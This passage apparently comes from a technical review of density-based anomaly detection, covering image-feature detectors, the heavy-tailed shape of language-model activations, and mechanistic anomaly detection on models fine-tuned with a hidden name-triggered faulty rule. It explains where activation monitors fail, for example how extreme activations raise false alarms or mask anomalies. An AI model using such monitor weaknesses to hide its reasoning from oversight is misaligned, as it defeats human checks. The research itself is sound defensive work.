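Changing the encoder affects results far more than changing the detector. The largest gap between detectors on any one encoder is 0.065, while diffusion density ranges from 0.638 to 0.952 across encoders. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, diffusion density had an AUROC of 0.414 on iNaturalist, which means that ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to have lower density than the anomalies. Moving from pixels to features therefore does not always prevent this reversal.

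A test on microscope images of tissue, where the normal images were tumour-free and the anomalies had tumours, gave the same pattern. Diffusion density scored 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, and 0.894 on features from an encoder trained on tissue images.

On ImageNet-O, the performance of even a plain Gaussian detector can depend heavily on the features it uses. The Gaussians in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* scored 0.594 on a ResNet-50, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.928 on ViT. Part of this difference may come from ViT's earlier training on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-O's images come. Li and colleagues found that when anomalies came from this collection, networks that had trained on it detected them much better, with hardly any change in accuracy. Such anomalies are new to the density model but not to the encoder,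 so these results may overstate how well the detectors would work on images unfamiliar to both.

### Flexible models and plain Gaussians

In Ding and colleagues' results, a diffusion model brought little or no benefit over Gaussians, although it should describe normal features better if they have a complicated shape. Even with the predicted class, the diffusion model beat the Mahalanobis detector on only one encoder, ViT, by 0.003. It did worse on the other five labelled encoders, by up to 0.042. Ding and colleagues suggest that features with over 2,000 dimensions, as in RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT, may need a larger diffusion network.

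Järve and colleagues found that diffusion had a large advantage on some data, but they compared it with a weaker Gaussian. They used the 512 features of a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, because earlier studies that used it had left unclear whether the improvement came from better features or better density estimates. Their single Gaussian and their mixture of 20 to 50 components both had diagonal covariances. The table gives AUROCs for near and far anomalies. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

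| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| One diagonal Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Diagonal mixture | 0.629 / 0.648 | 0.636 / 0.751 | 0.649 / 0.658 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

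On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the diffusion model easily beat both diagonal models. Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators detect anomalies better, except on ImageNet-200, where they suspect the diffusion model failed because it was undertrained or badly tuned. But the mixture did worse than the single Gaussian in five of the six comparisons, even though it should fit at least as well.

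The relative Mahalanobis detector still uses Gaussians, but it keeps the correlations between features. It takes the smallest squared distance to a class mean and subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together. This score amounts to a ratio of two densities, and the detector beat the diffusion density in every column. Both this detector and nearest neighbours did well on the ImageNet-200 features, so those features clearly contain useful information, and the encoder can't be the main reason the diffusion model failed there.

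Järve and colleagues also scored images by the first term of the diffusion formula alone, the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path. Dropping the expansion term improved the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and slightly worsened them on CIFAR-100. The score without that term is no longer the density of the features, so using the exact density made detection worse on two of the three datasets.

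A mixture's density may also be little better at detecting anomalies than the distance to its nearest component. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) call the smallest Mahalanobis distance suboptimal because it does not exactly track a mixture's density, and they propose using the density instead, with one component per class and a shared covariance. Both scores had an average AUROC of 0.932 on CIFAR-10 and 0.827 on CIFAR-100.

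The near-tie arises because, with equal weights and a shared covariance, the log-density differs from the score of the nearest component by a constant plus a term no larger than the logarithm of the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 2.3, and the term gets close to it only for a point about equally far from all ten means. In 512 dimensions, half the squared distance of normal points from their own mean has a standard deviation of 16, so the extra term rarely changes the ranking.

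On present evidence, when labels are available, a well-estimated Gaussian for each class with a shared covariance is a better starting point than a diffusion model. The Gaussian model takes far less computation, and the diffusion model has not reliably beaten it. The comparison is less settled without labels, because Ding and colleagues did not test a Gaussian mixture on the encoders trained without them.

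### Which anomalies stand out

Feature density works best when anomalies look very different from the normal images. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a normalizing flow on the features of an ImageNet classifier. It detected textures with an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.904 for the best of the other methods they tested. On iNaturalist and two collections of photographed scenes, its AUROC was between 0.725 and 0.818, lower than that of a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence score.

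Detecting anomalies that resemble normal images depends more on what the encoder has learned. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 features from three encoders. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and ResNet-50 is a conventional network. Each cell gives the AUROC for diffusion density first, then for distance to nearby training images.

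| Encoder | House numbers | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Damaged CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.907 / 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 / 0.978 | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.569 / 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 / 0.970 | 0.770 / 0.775 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

Density detected textures and faces almost perfectly with all three encoders. Each encoder was best at detecting one kind of harder anomaly. DINOv2's training encourages features that change little when an image is blurred or noisy, so it separates new classes well but barely detects damaged images. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose, since a classifier that still recognizes a blurred cat may not need an alarm.

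The nearest-neighbour distance did better in seven of the nine comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On DINOv2, it scored 0.867 on damaged images where density scored 0.569, so the features still contained some information about the damage. Poor density estimates probably explain some of the gap. When Bhuyan standardised each of ResNet-50's features before fitting, the AUROC on new classes rose from 0.697 to 0.770. Standardising is a linear change of coordinates, which would leave the ranking unchanged if the densities were exact.

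Density-like scores can also fail on anomalies that look nothing like the normal images. Bhuyan trained a ResNet-50 to classify CIFAR-100 and used Mahalanobis distance to detect celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.282. Diffusion densities on the three pretrained encoders scored at least 0.947 on the same task.

When the kind of anomaly is unknown, one can combine encoders. Bhuyan's detector converts each encoder's density to a rank among held-out normal images and uses the lowest rank. Each added encoder is another chance of a false alarm, so the cut-off has to allow for this, as with the noise test for flows. With CIFAR-10 as normal, the combination scored 0.951 on house numbers, 0.942 on new classes and 0.963 on damaged images. The best single encoder for each kind of anomaly scored slightly higher, but no single encoder did well on all three.

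Bhuyan also found a way to predict which encoders would be sensitive to damage, by blurring normal images, adding noise and measuring how far their average log-density fell. The size of the fall ranked six models in the same order as their AUROCs on damaged images. This check needs no real anomalies, but using blur and noise means guessing what the anomalies will look like.

### The wrong-question objection

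Li and colleagues argue that distance or density in feature space shows only whether an image's features are unusual, while the user wants to know whether the image came from a different source. Detectors based on these measures can therefore miss anomalies with ordinary features, like the dogs among the cats, and flag normal images with unusual ones.

Features that capture more detail for some classes than for others can also mislead a density model. In an example from Li and colleagues, the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the images show dogs, half show cats, and the breeds are equally common within each species, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that captures every breed would treat dogs as far more anomalous than cats, which is useless for detecting other animals.

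They tested the objection on four networks trained on ImageNet and estimated two sources of error. To find out how much information the features contained, they trained a linear classifier on both normal and anomalous features. Even this classifier made errors on the harder collections. With the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes absent from ImageNet's 1,000.

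Other methods that use the same features could have a lower error than a linear classifier, although Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's error irreducible for any such method. If anomalies surrounded the normal points evenly on all sides, no flat boundary could separate them, but distance from the centre easily could. The error therefore suggests that some anomalies are hard to separate, without proving that separating them is impossible.

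Irrelevant directions in feature space were the other source of error. Li and colleagues used the anomalies to help choose between 32 and 256 principal components to keep, then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance, which raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. For one network, the components that most improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. The best distance therefore depends on the anomalies and can't be identified from normal data alone.

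Training on sample anomalies helps only if later anomalies resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with one class for keyboards, one for porcupines, and a third for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Scores based on the classifier's confidence have the same problem. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is often uncertain about normal images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, four confidence-based scores each missed more than 60% of anomalies on average over 14 networks and three collections.

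No distance or density can suit every kind of anomaly, but that doesn't make density a poor choice when the anomalies are unknown. Järve and colleagues prove that it is the best choice when anomalies are spread uniformly. With good encoders, density models have also reached AUROCs above 0.95 on several kinds of anomaly they never trained on. But these results depend on whether the encoder's training happened to preserve the differences between normal data and the anomalies, which one can't confirm without examples of the anomalies.

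### When a better fit detects less

Li and colleagues also argue that a more accurate density can make a worse detector. In their one-dimensional example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model with its mean far below zero gives 0.921, because larger values then get higher anomaly scores.

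The wrong model scores higher only because the anomalies are on the right-hand side. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the exact density would still score 0.855. The exact density is the safer choice when we don't know which side the anomalies are on.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect on real features. They fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, with a shared covariance, then gradually replaced that covariance with one that has the same variance in every direction. As they did so, the fit to normal images steadily worsened and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The fitted covariance weights all 2,048 directions equally, including many in which normal images hardly vary. Those directions probably contain little information about new classes.

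Ding and colleagues report the opposite for diffusion models on DINOv2 features, where models that fitted normal images better also detected anomalies better. They varied the number of layers, the learning rate and the training time, so their worst models may have failed to learn the main structure of the data. Both findings can hold if detection requires a rough fit but further accuracy comes from modelling details that are irrelevant to the test anomalies.

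The flow that Cook and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 features fits this explanation. After its first epoch (one pass through the training data), it separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961. After almost 1,000 epochs, the AUROC had fallen to 0.844. Overfitting was only part of the cause, because the AUROC began to fall while the flow's fit to held-out normal images was still improving. The density it assigned to the house numbers was also rising. The best time to stop training depended on which anomalies the flow had to detect, so Cook and colleagues trained every flow for a single epoch.

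## The measured shape of language-model activations

Density detectors for language models usually describe activations with Gaussians. Measurements suggest that Gaussians often fit poorly because extreme values are more common than they predict, and that many of these values carry ordinary information about the text. A detector that treats them as anomalies will raise false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on where the extreme values occur, how the detector combines them and how its user sets the cut-off.

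### Pooled values from GPT-2 and Pythia

One study measured six small, older models. Three were sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three were sizes of Pythia, a research family from 2023. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 200 input sentences for each pairing of one of ten subjects, such as economics, with one of twelve attributes, such as "in Japanese" or "in all upper case". For each pairing, the study pooled all of a layer's activations, fitted a range of standard curves to them, and recorded which fitted best.

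For Pythia, a logistic distribution or a close relative fitted best in 85% of cases. A logistic curve looks much like a Gaussian near the centre, but its tails fall off more slowly. Student's t-distribution can have much heavier tails, depending on its degrees of freedom, ν. Smaller values of ν give heavier tails, and very large values make the distribution almost Gaussian. It fitted best in 37% of cases for GPT-2 and 7.4% for Pythia, where ν was between 2 and 3.7.

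The pooled values also had small but clear peaks on both sides of the main one, and these were most distinct for Japanese sentences. The final layer of the smallest Pythia model had two almost symmetric peaks instead of one main peak. These shapes raise doubts about using Gaussian mixtures for anomaly detection. Enough Gaussians can approximate almost any distribution, but a mixture whose components already have the right tails should need fewer components and would probably fit better.

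The main limitation of pooling is that it discards which unit produced each value, and therefore how units vary together. Suppose every unit follows a Gaussian with mean 0, but half the units have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 2.1. The pooled values then have an excess kurtosis (a measure of tail heaviness that is zero for a Gaussian) of 1.2, the same as a logistic distribution. Yet a single Gaussian with a diagonal covariance would fit every unit perfectly. Pooling can produce a t-distribution in the same way, which *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) describes as an infinite sum of Gaussians with the same mean and different spreads. A side peak could come from one unit whose mean is far from the others'.

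A larger survey, *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has the same limitation. It fitted t-distributions to the layers of 30 networks to find better ways of storing numbers in four bits. For activations, the best-fitting ν averaged 2.98 in LLaMA2-7B and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. But on LLaMA2-7B, the largest gap between the fitted and measured cumulative distributions was only 2.2 percentage points smaller for the t-distribution than for a Gaussian. That gap mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, so it shows little about how well either one fits the tails.

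The shape also depends on where in the network the values are measured. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that values entering the main blocks of Llama-3-8B looked roughly Gaussian, while those inside the blocks looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a logistic distribution.

### Ordinary content in the tails

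A follow-up study of the same six models tested whether the pooled values could identify a sentence's subject and attribute. It used 80% of the sentences to estimate the density of each layer's values for every subject-attribute pair. For each remaining sentence, it chose the pair that gave the sentence's values the highest total log-density. A second version used only values in the side peaks far from the centre, often just a few dozen per layer.

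In all three GPT-2 models and the largest Pythia model, using only these extreme values worked slightly better than using all the values. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a category's sentences found with the share of predictions that are right, rose by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. On the two smaller Pythia models, using only the extreme values failed almost completely, for unknown reasons.

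Japanese was easy to recognise, and Spanish and all upper case were fairly easy. Subjects were harder, with many F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.35, where random guessing among the ten subjects would give about 0.1. An extreme activation may therefore mean only that a sentence is in Japanese or in capitals. A detector whose normal data are nearly all English could flag harmless Japanese requests.

Image classifiers also rely on their largest activations. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, studied three networks on four datasets and found that a Gaussian fitted the activations very poorly after the first layer. Removing the highest activations destroyed accuracy, while removing low ones did little harm. Pairs of units were nearly uncorrelated at ordinary values but tended to reach extreme values together.

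### The cost of assuming Gaussian tails

The table shows what happens if normal activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The last two columns show how much a single unit's log-density falls from the centre to 10 and 100 standard deviations away.

| Distribution of each unit | Share beyond 4 standard deviations | Average number among 4,096 units | Fall in log-density at 10 | Fall in log-density at 100 |
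|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.006% | 0.26 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Logistic | 0.14% | 5.8 | 17 | 180 |
| Laplace | 0.35% | 14 | 14 | 141 |
| t with ν = 3 | 0.62% | 25 | 9 | 18 |

With a threshold of four standard deviations per unit, a monitor would therefore find an average of 5.8 false outliers in a normal vector if the units were logistic, compared with 0.26 if they were Gaussian. If the units were independent and a single outlier triggered an alarm, the monitor would flag 99.7% of normal vectors in the logistic case and 23% in the Gaussian case. Correlation between units would not change the average number of outliers, but it would concentrate them in fewer vectors.

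Heavy tails matter much less for a detector that scores a single number. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) fits a Gaussian to the angle between a prompt's activation vector and a reference direction, and uses low density as the anomaly score. Any symmetric curve with one peak at the same centre would rank the prompts identically. If the angles have heavier tails than the Gaussian, setting the cut-off on held-out prompts restores the intended false-alarm rate without changing the ranking.

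Scores that add up many units are more sensitive to the tails. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) standardises the change in each unit between layers, then combines the squares into a distance. Suppose a similar distance covers 4,096 independent units. If the units are Gaussian, a cut-off of about 4,310 on the squared distance gives 1% false alarms. If they are logistic, the same cut-off would give about 3%, and it would have to rise to about 4,370 to bring the rate back to 1%. The increase is small because most of the extra variation averages out.

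With t-distributed units and ν = 3, variation across units no longer averages out. In 1% of non-anomalous vectors, the largest value would be at least 56 standard deviations from its mean, adding more than 3,100 to the squared distance by itself. The cut-off would have to rise by thousands, and the detector would then miss any anomaly that shifts many units slightly. So it matters a great deal whether individual units have tails this heavy or only the pooled values do.

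### A few enormous activations

Some units in newer models reach extreme values on ordinary text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied these "massive activations" in Llama and Qwen models. The values are often several orders of magnitude larger than typical activations. They occur in a few units on a few tokens, and the affected units rise together in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the second layer adds these values and the 31st cancels them, so they can appear in the input to a detector placed anywhere between those layers.

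Massive activations are not a sign that the text is unusual. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed sequences of five random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B and found massive activations at the first token. Across six models from four families, they traced the effect to a single unit in the input to an early feed-forward block. When they replaced the block's input with random numbers, placing the largest number in that unit, but not in other units, triggered massive activations of up to about 400. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also reports massive activations in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, at the marker that opens the text.

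A detector that reads only the last token of a response, as Chen and colleagues' did, should mostly avoid these values. But they can hide anomalies from a Gaussian fitted to every token. Suppose a unit has a value of 400 at the first of 500 tokens, and a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 over the rest. Its overall standard deviation is then about 18, so an anomalous value of 10 at a later token is only about half a standard deviation from the mean. A mixture can avoid this by giving the first tokens their own component. Leaving those tokens out is simpler, but the detector then can't check them.

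### Heavy tails along meaningful directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions in activation space along which the data look least Gaussian. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to a million activation vectors at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They first scaled every vector to the same length, which reduces the influence of very large activations.

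Values along random directions were close to Gaussian. Those along the ICA directions had much heavier tails, as expected, since ICA searches for heavy tails. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large set, provide stronger evidence. Their directions also had heavier tails than random ones, although their training doesn't search for heavy tails. Each measurement covers one direction across many tokens, so pooling units with different spreads can't explain the heavy tails.

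Expert annotators found a usable description, such as language about video games or scientific citations, for 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA directions. One direction in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. In a test sentence, its value was −22.4 at "after" and −1.0 when Liu and Han replaced the word with "when".

ICA scales each direction to a standard deviation of 1, so "after" was about 22 standard deviations from the mean. Under a single Gaussian with a full covariance, this direction alone would lower the log-density by about 250. GPT-2 Small has 768 units per layer, and the log-density of samples from a 768-dimensional Gaussian has a standard deviation of only about 20. A common English word could therefore look like an extreme anomaly. Checking a few random directions would probably not reveal the problem, because each one blends many meaningful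 directions, which tends to produce a bell curve.

Liu and Han did not test anomaly detection. Their results suggest that a single Gaussian models individual tokens poorly, but they don't show how often a mixture would raise false alarms, since a mixture can give common words their own components.

### Models of whole activation vectors

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussians to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activation vectors for each mixture. They avoided full covariances by letting each component vary freely in only ten directions, with the same background noise for all components:

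Σₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

Wₖ holds the component's ten directions, and Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. At 4,096 dimensions, Wₖ has 40,960 entries, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance, and it keeps the strongest correlations, which a diagonal covariance would lose.

Some components covered a single word, such as "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. In the mixtures with 8,000 components, 61% of the components checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. So a component is often only part of a natural group, which weakens the case for giving each one its own cut-off. Shafran and colleagues used the mixtures to locate concepts and steer the models' output, not to detect anomalies.

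In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion activation vectors from the middle layer of a Llama model, without assuming any shape for the distribution. Generated and real activations were hard to tell apart on a plot of their two main directions. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations.

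These checks are weak tests of non-Gaussian structure. The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so samples from one Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance would score as well as real activations. Steering provides better evidence that the diffusion model learned something useful. It adds a vector to the activations to change the language model's output. Luo and colleagues used the diffusion model to move the altered activations back toward realistic ones, which made the steered text more fluent, but they did not compare it with a Gaussian mixture.

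They also didn't test it on anomalies, though they suggest that activations it reconstructs badly might be unusual. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tested this kind of reconstruction score on three tabular datasets and found that it matched or beat several older detectors. It is less clear whether the score would work on language-model activations, since diffusion densities rarely beat well-estimated Gaussians on the image features that Ding and colleagues tested.

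### Mixtures with heavier tails

The most direct remedy is to replace each Gaussian component with a multivariate t-distribution. Its density is proportional to

(1 + Dₖ(x)²/ν)^(−(ν + d)/2)

where Dₖ(x) is the Mahalanobis distance computed with the component's scale matrix, and d is the number of dimensions. *Robust mixture of experts modeling using the t distribution* (2017) traces the use of such mixtures for data with outliers to work from 1998 and 2000.

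EM still fits the mixture, but it gives each point an extra weight of (ν + d)/(ν + Dₖ(x)²) when updating a component's mean and scale. In one dimension with ν = 3, a point at distance 1 has a weight of 1 and a point at distance 10 has a weight of 0.04. A few extreme values therefore distort the fit much less than they would with a Gaussian. *Pro-t-VAE* (2026) learns a separate ν for each cluster, so some clusters can have heavier tails than others.

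With only one component, switching from a Gaussian to a t-distribution may change little. Both densities fall steadily with Mahalanobis distance, so they rank inputs identically if they have the same centre and shape. Any improvement has to come from estimating the centre and shape better. With several components, the tails also affect the relative density of points near different components.

The multivariate t-distribution also fits massive activations poorly. It allows for a whole vector being unusually large, but assigns very low density when one unit is large and the rest are ordinary. If one of 4,096 units is 100 times the typical size of the others, the log-density falls by about 2,530 with ν = 3, compared with 5,000 for a Gaussian. Giving each unit its own t-distribution reduces the drop to about 18, but ignores correlations within the component.

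Heavy-tailed mixtures have been used for anomaly detection outside language models. *Robust Audio Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses a mixture of t-distributions to predict the next part of a recording, and *Towards a Unified Framework of Clustering-based Anomaly Detection* (2024) fits one to learned features. These mixtures tolerate extreme values, which is useful when ordinary words or languages produce them. But this tolerance also makes an anomaly harder to detect when it consists of an extreme value in a few units, because such a value lowers the log-density much less than it would under a Gaussian.

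## Detecting faulty reasoning in fine-tuned language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect, from a model's internal workings, when the model reaches an answer in an unusual way. Paul Christiano described this aim in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 account of the Alignment Research Center's research plans. In his example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. On some inputs, it may predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The detector must distinguish the second case from the first.

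Christiano distinguishes detecting abnormal reasoning from detecting unusual inputs, since a model may handle an ordinary input abnormally or an unusual one normally. Johnston and colleagues tested whether simple statistics could still detect abnormal reasoning. They hypothesised that it produces activations that are outliers among those from normal reasoning. Under this hypothesis, density and distance serve as proxies for a difference in reasoning.

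### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran the experiments and published early results on its blog before the paper. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on twelve sets of questions. Some sets cover arithmetic, and others topics such as city populations, the sentiment of a text, or whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

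Every prompt contains a name. The models learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and by a faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" ones. In the addition questions, the faulty rule adds 1 to the first digit of the sum, so the model should accept 12 + 14 = 36 when the prompt has a Bob-like name. It should reject 12 + 14 = 27 with either kind of name, so rejecting that sum does not show which rule the model used.

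The detectors had to generalise from easy questions to hard ones.

1. Collect trusted data, which are Alice examples from the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four of the Alice-like names.
2. Record the model's activations on these examples and fit a detector to them.
3. Score Alice and Bob examples from the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each kind.
4. Compute the AUROC for separating Bob examples from Alice examples.

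An earlier version of the task had only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging every prompt without "Alice". Adding names made detection harder on many datasets. It may not have removed the shortcut completely, because the model still has to distinguish the two kinds of name, and a detector could respond to that distinction rather than to the faulty rule. The results for modular addition on Mistral give some reason to suspect this. Johnston and colleagues list it among the datasets where the model failed to learn distinct behaviour for the two kinds of name, yet several detectors separated the two almost perfectly.

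### A Gaussian mixture fitted to the test data

Johnston and colleagues tested "online" detectors, which had only the trusted data, and "offline" detectors, which also had the test examples, without labels showing which were Bob's. The Gaussian mixture was an offline detector, unlike the mixtures in earlier sections, which modelled only normal data. It started with one Gaussian fitted to the trusted activations and another fitted to the test activations, then refined both with EM.

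Ideally, one Gaussian ends up describing Alice's examples and the other Bob's. A simpler detector, the likelihood ratio, uses the two starting Gaussians without refining them. It divides an example's density under the trusted Gaussian by its density under the test Gaussian, and a low ratio indicates an anomaly.

In ideal conditions the likelihood ratio is an excellent score. Suppose easy and hard Alice examples have the same density p_A, Bob examples have density p_B, and Bob examples make up a share b of the test data. The ratio is then

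p_A / ((1 − b) p_A + b p_B)

This score always falls as the density ratio p_B/p_A rises, so it ranks examples exactly as that ideal ratio would. Using it doesn't require guessing where anomalies fall, because the test data contain them.

Neither condition holds well here. Hard Alice examples differ from easy ones, so some normal examples also look unlike the trusted data. A single Gaussian also has to describe a test set that mixes Alice and Bob examples. Refining the pair of Gaussians should help with the second problem.

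### Quantum entropy

The most successful offline detector used a score called quantum entropy, adapted from a 2021 method for finding poisoned training data. The score is based on directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do.

1. Shift and rescale all activations so that the trusted data have mean 0, a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlations. This is called whitening.
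2. Compute the covariance Σ of the whitened test data. If the test data resembled the trusted data, Σ would be close to the identity matrix I, with a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. Score each whitened test vector h, giving more weight to directions with excess variance.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses a score of this form:

score = hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

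Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and α controls the extra weight. If α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the direction of greatest variance. At α = 4, that direction has e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of a direction with no excess variance.

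For example, suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, half the test examples are Bob's, and his are shifted by four standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds 16 to the average squared Mahalanobis distance, but chance variation in that distance has a standard deviation of about 45, so the full distance gives an AUROC of only 0.60. Bob's examples also raise the test variance in the shifted direction from 1 to 5, which makes the direction easy to find. Measuring distance along that direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.995.

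The method needs many anomalies of the same kind. If only 1% of the test examples were Bob's, the variance in the shifted direction would be 1.16. Even with 10,000 test examples, chance alone would give some other direction an apparent variance of about 1.7. Quantum entropy is therefore much better suited to detecting a faulty rule that a model applies repeatedly than to catching an anomaly the first time it occurs.

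### Matching the datasets

On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.778 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.936 for quantum entropy. These averages are not directly comparable. The quantum entropy average covers nine datasets and combines the scores from all layers, while the detailed results for the mixture cover seven datasets, one layer at a time. The detailed results for the likelihood ratio cover nine datasets.

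The mixture has no scores for two datasets, modular addition and modular multiplication. Both were easy, and the likelihood ratio scored 1.000 on each at layer 19. If the likelihood ratio's average of 0.828 includes two scores of 1.000, its average on the other seven datasets is 0.779, almost identical to the mixture's 0.778.

The next table compares the detectors on the seven shared datasets. The first four columns give single-layer AUROC, averaged over layers. The last column is for quantum entropy with all layers combined.

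| Dataset | Mahalanobis, trusted data only | Gaussian mixture | Likelihood ratio | Quantum entropy | Quantum entropy, layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.902 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.812 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.867 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.636 | 0.642 | 0.746 | 0.975 |
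| NLI | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.630 | 0.814 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.464 | 0.463 | 0.465 | 0.481 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.780 | 0.918 |

Quantum entropy beats the mixture on all seven datasets, but its average lead is 0.067, well below the 0.158 implied by the published averages. Much of quantum entropy's high published score comes from combining layers. Johnston and colleagues don't report the mixture's combined-layer results for each dataset, so it is unclear how much the mixture would have gained from combining layers.

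The mixture also did no better than the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the trusted data, a single-Gaussian detector that never saw the test examples. The ranking of the two is uncertain because EleutherAI's earlier results give the Mahalanobis detector an average of 0.699 on these datasets, mainly because it scored much lower on the population dataset. At best, the second Gaussian and the extra data improved detection very little.

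Its scores never differ from the likelihood ratio's by more than 0.006, so refining the two Gaussians apparently changed almost nothing. Overfitting is a likely reason, because the datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions, and a Gaussian fits the points used to estimate it much better than new ones. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions and 5,000 points, the density at a typical point is more than a trillion times as high under the Gaussian fitted to it as under one fitted to other points from the same source. EM would then assign every test example to the test Gaussian and leave both Gaussians unchanged.

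Averaging over layers hides some strong results at individual layers. At layer 19, the mixture scored 1.000 on addition and subtraction, 0.980 on hemisphere and 0.956 on population. It scored only 0.500 on NLI and 0.396 on SciQ at the same layer, so choosing a good layer did not help on every task.

### A flow trained on the base model

The most direct test of a flexible density model used Llama. EleutherAI already had normalising flows trained on activations from the base model, the version before fine-tuning. These flows turn an activation vector into one whose entries should be independent and Laplace-distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

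Johnston and colleagues scored the transformed vectors by their density under the flow's fixed Laplace distribution and, separately, by their Mahalanobis distance, using a mean and covariance estimated from the trusted examples. Density averaged an AUROC of 0.581, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.737.

Those averages cover ten datasets, including three (NLI, SciQ and hemisphere) on which Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob. These three had little faulty reasoning to detect, and both scores were near or below chance. The table shows the AUROC for the other seven, averaged over single layers.

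| Dataset | Density under the flow | Mahalanobis distance after the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.475 | 0.994 |
| Subtraction | 0.507 | 0.998 |
| Modular addition | 0.477 | 0.954 |
| Multiplication | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.473 | 0.475 |
| Sentiment | 0.547 | 0.548 |

On these datasets the averages are 0.62 and 0.85. The transformed activations for addition clearly contained the information needed to separate Bob from Alice, but the flow's density did not reflect it.

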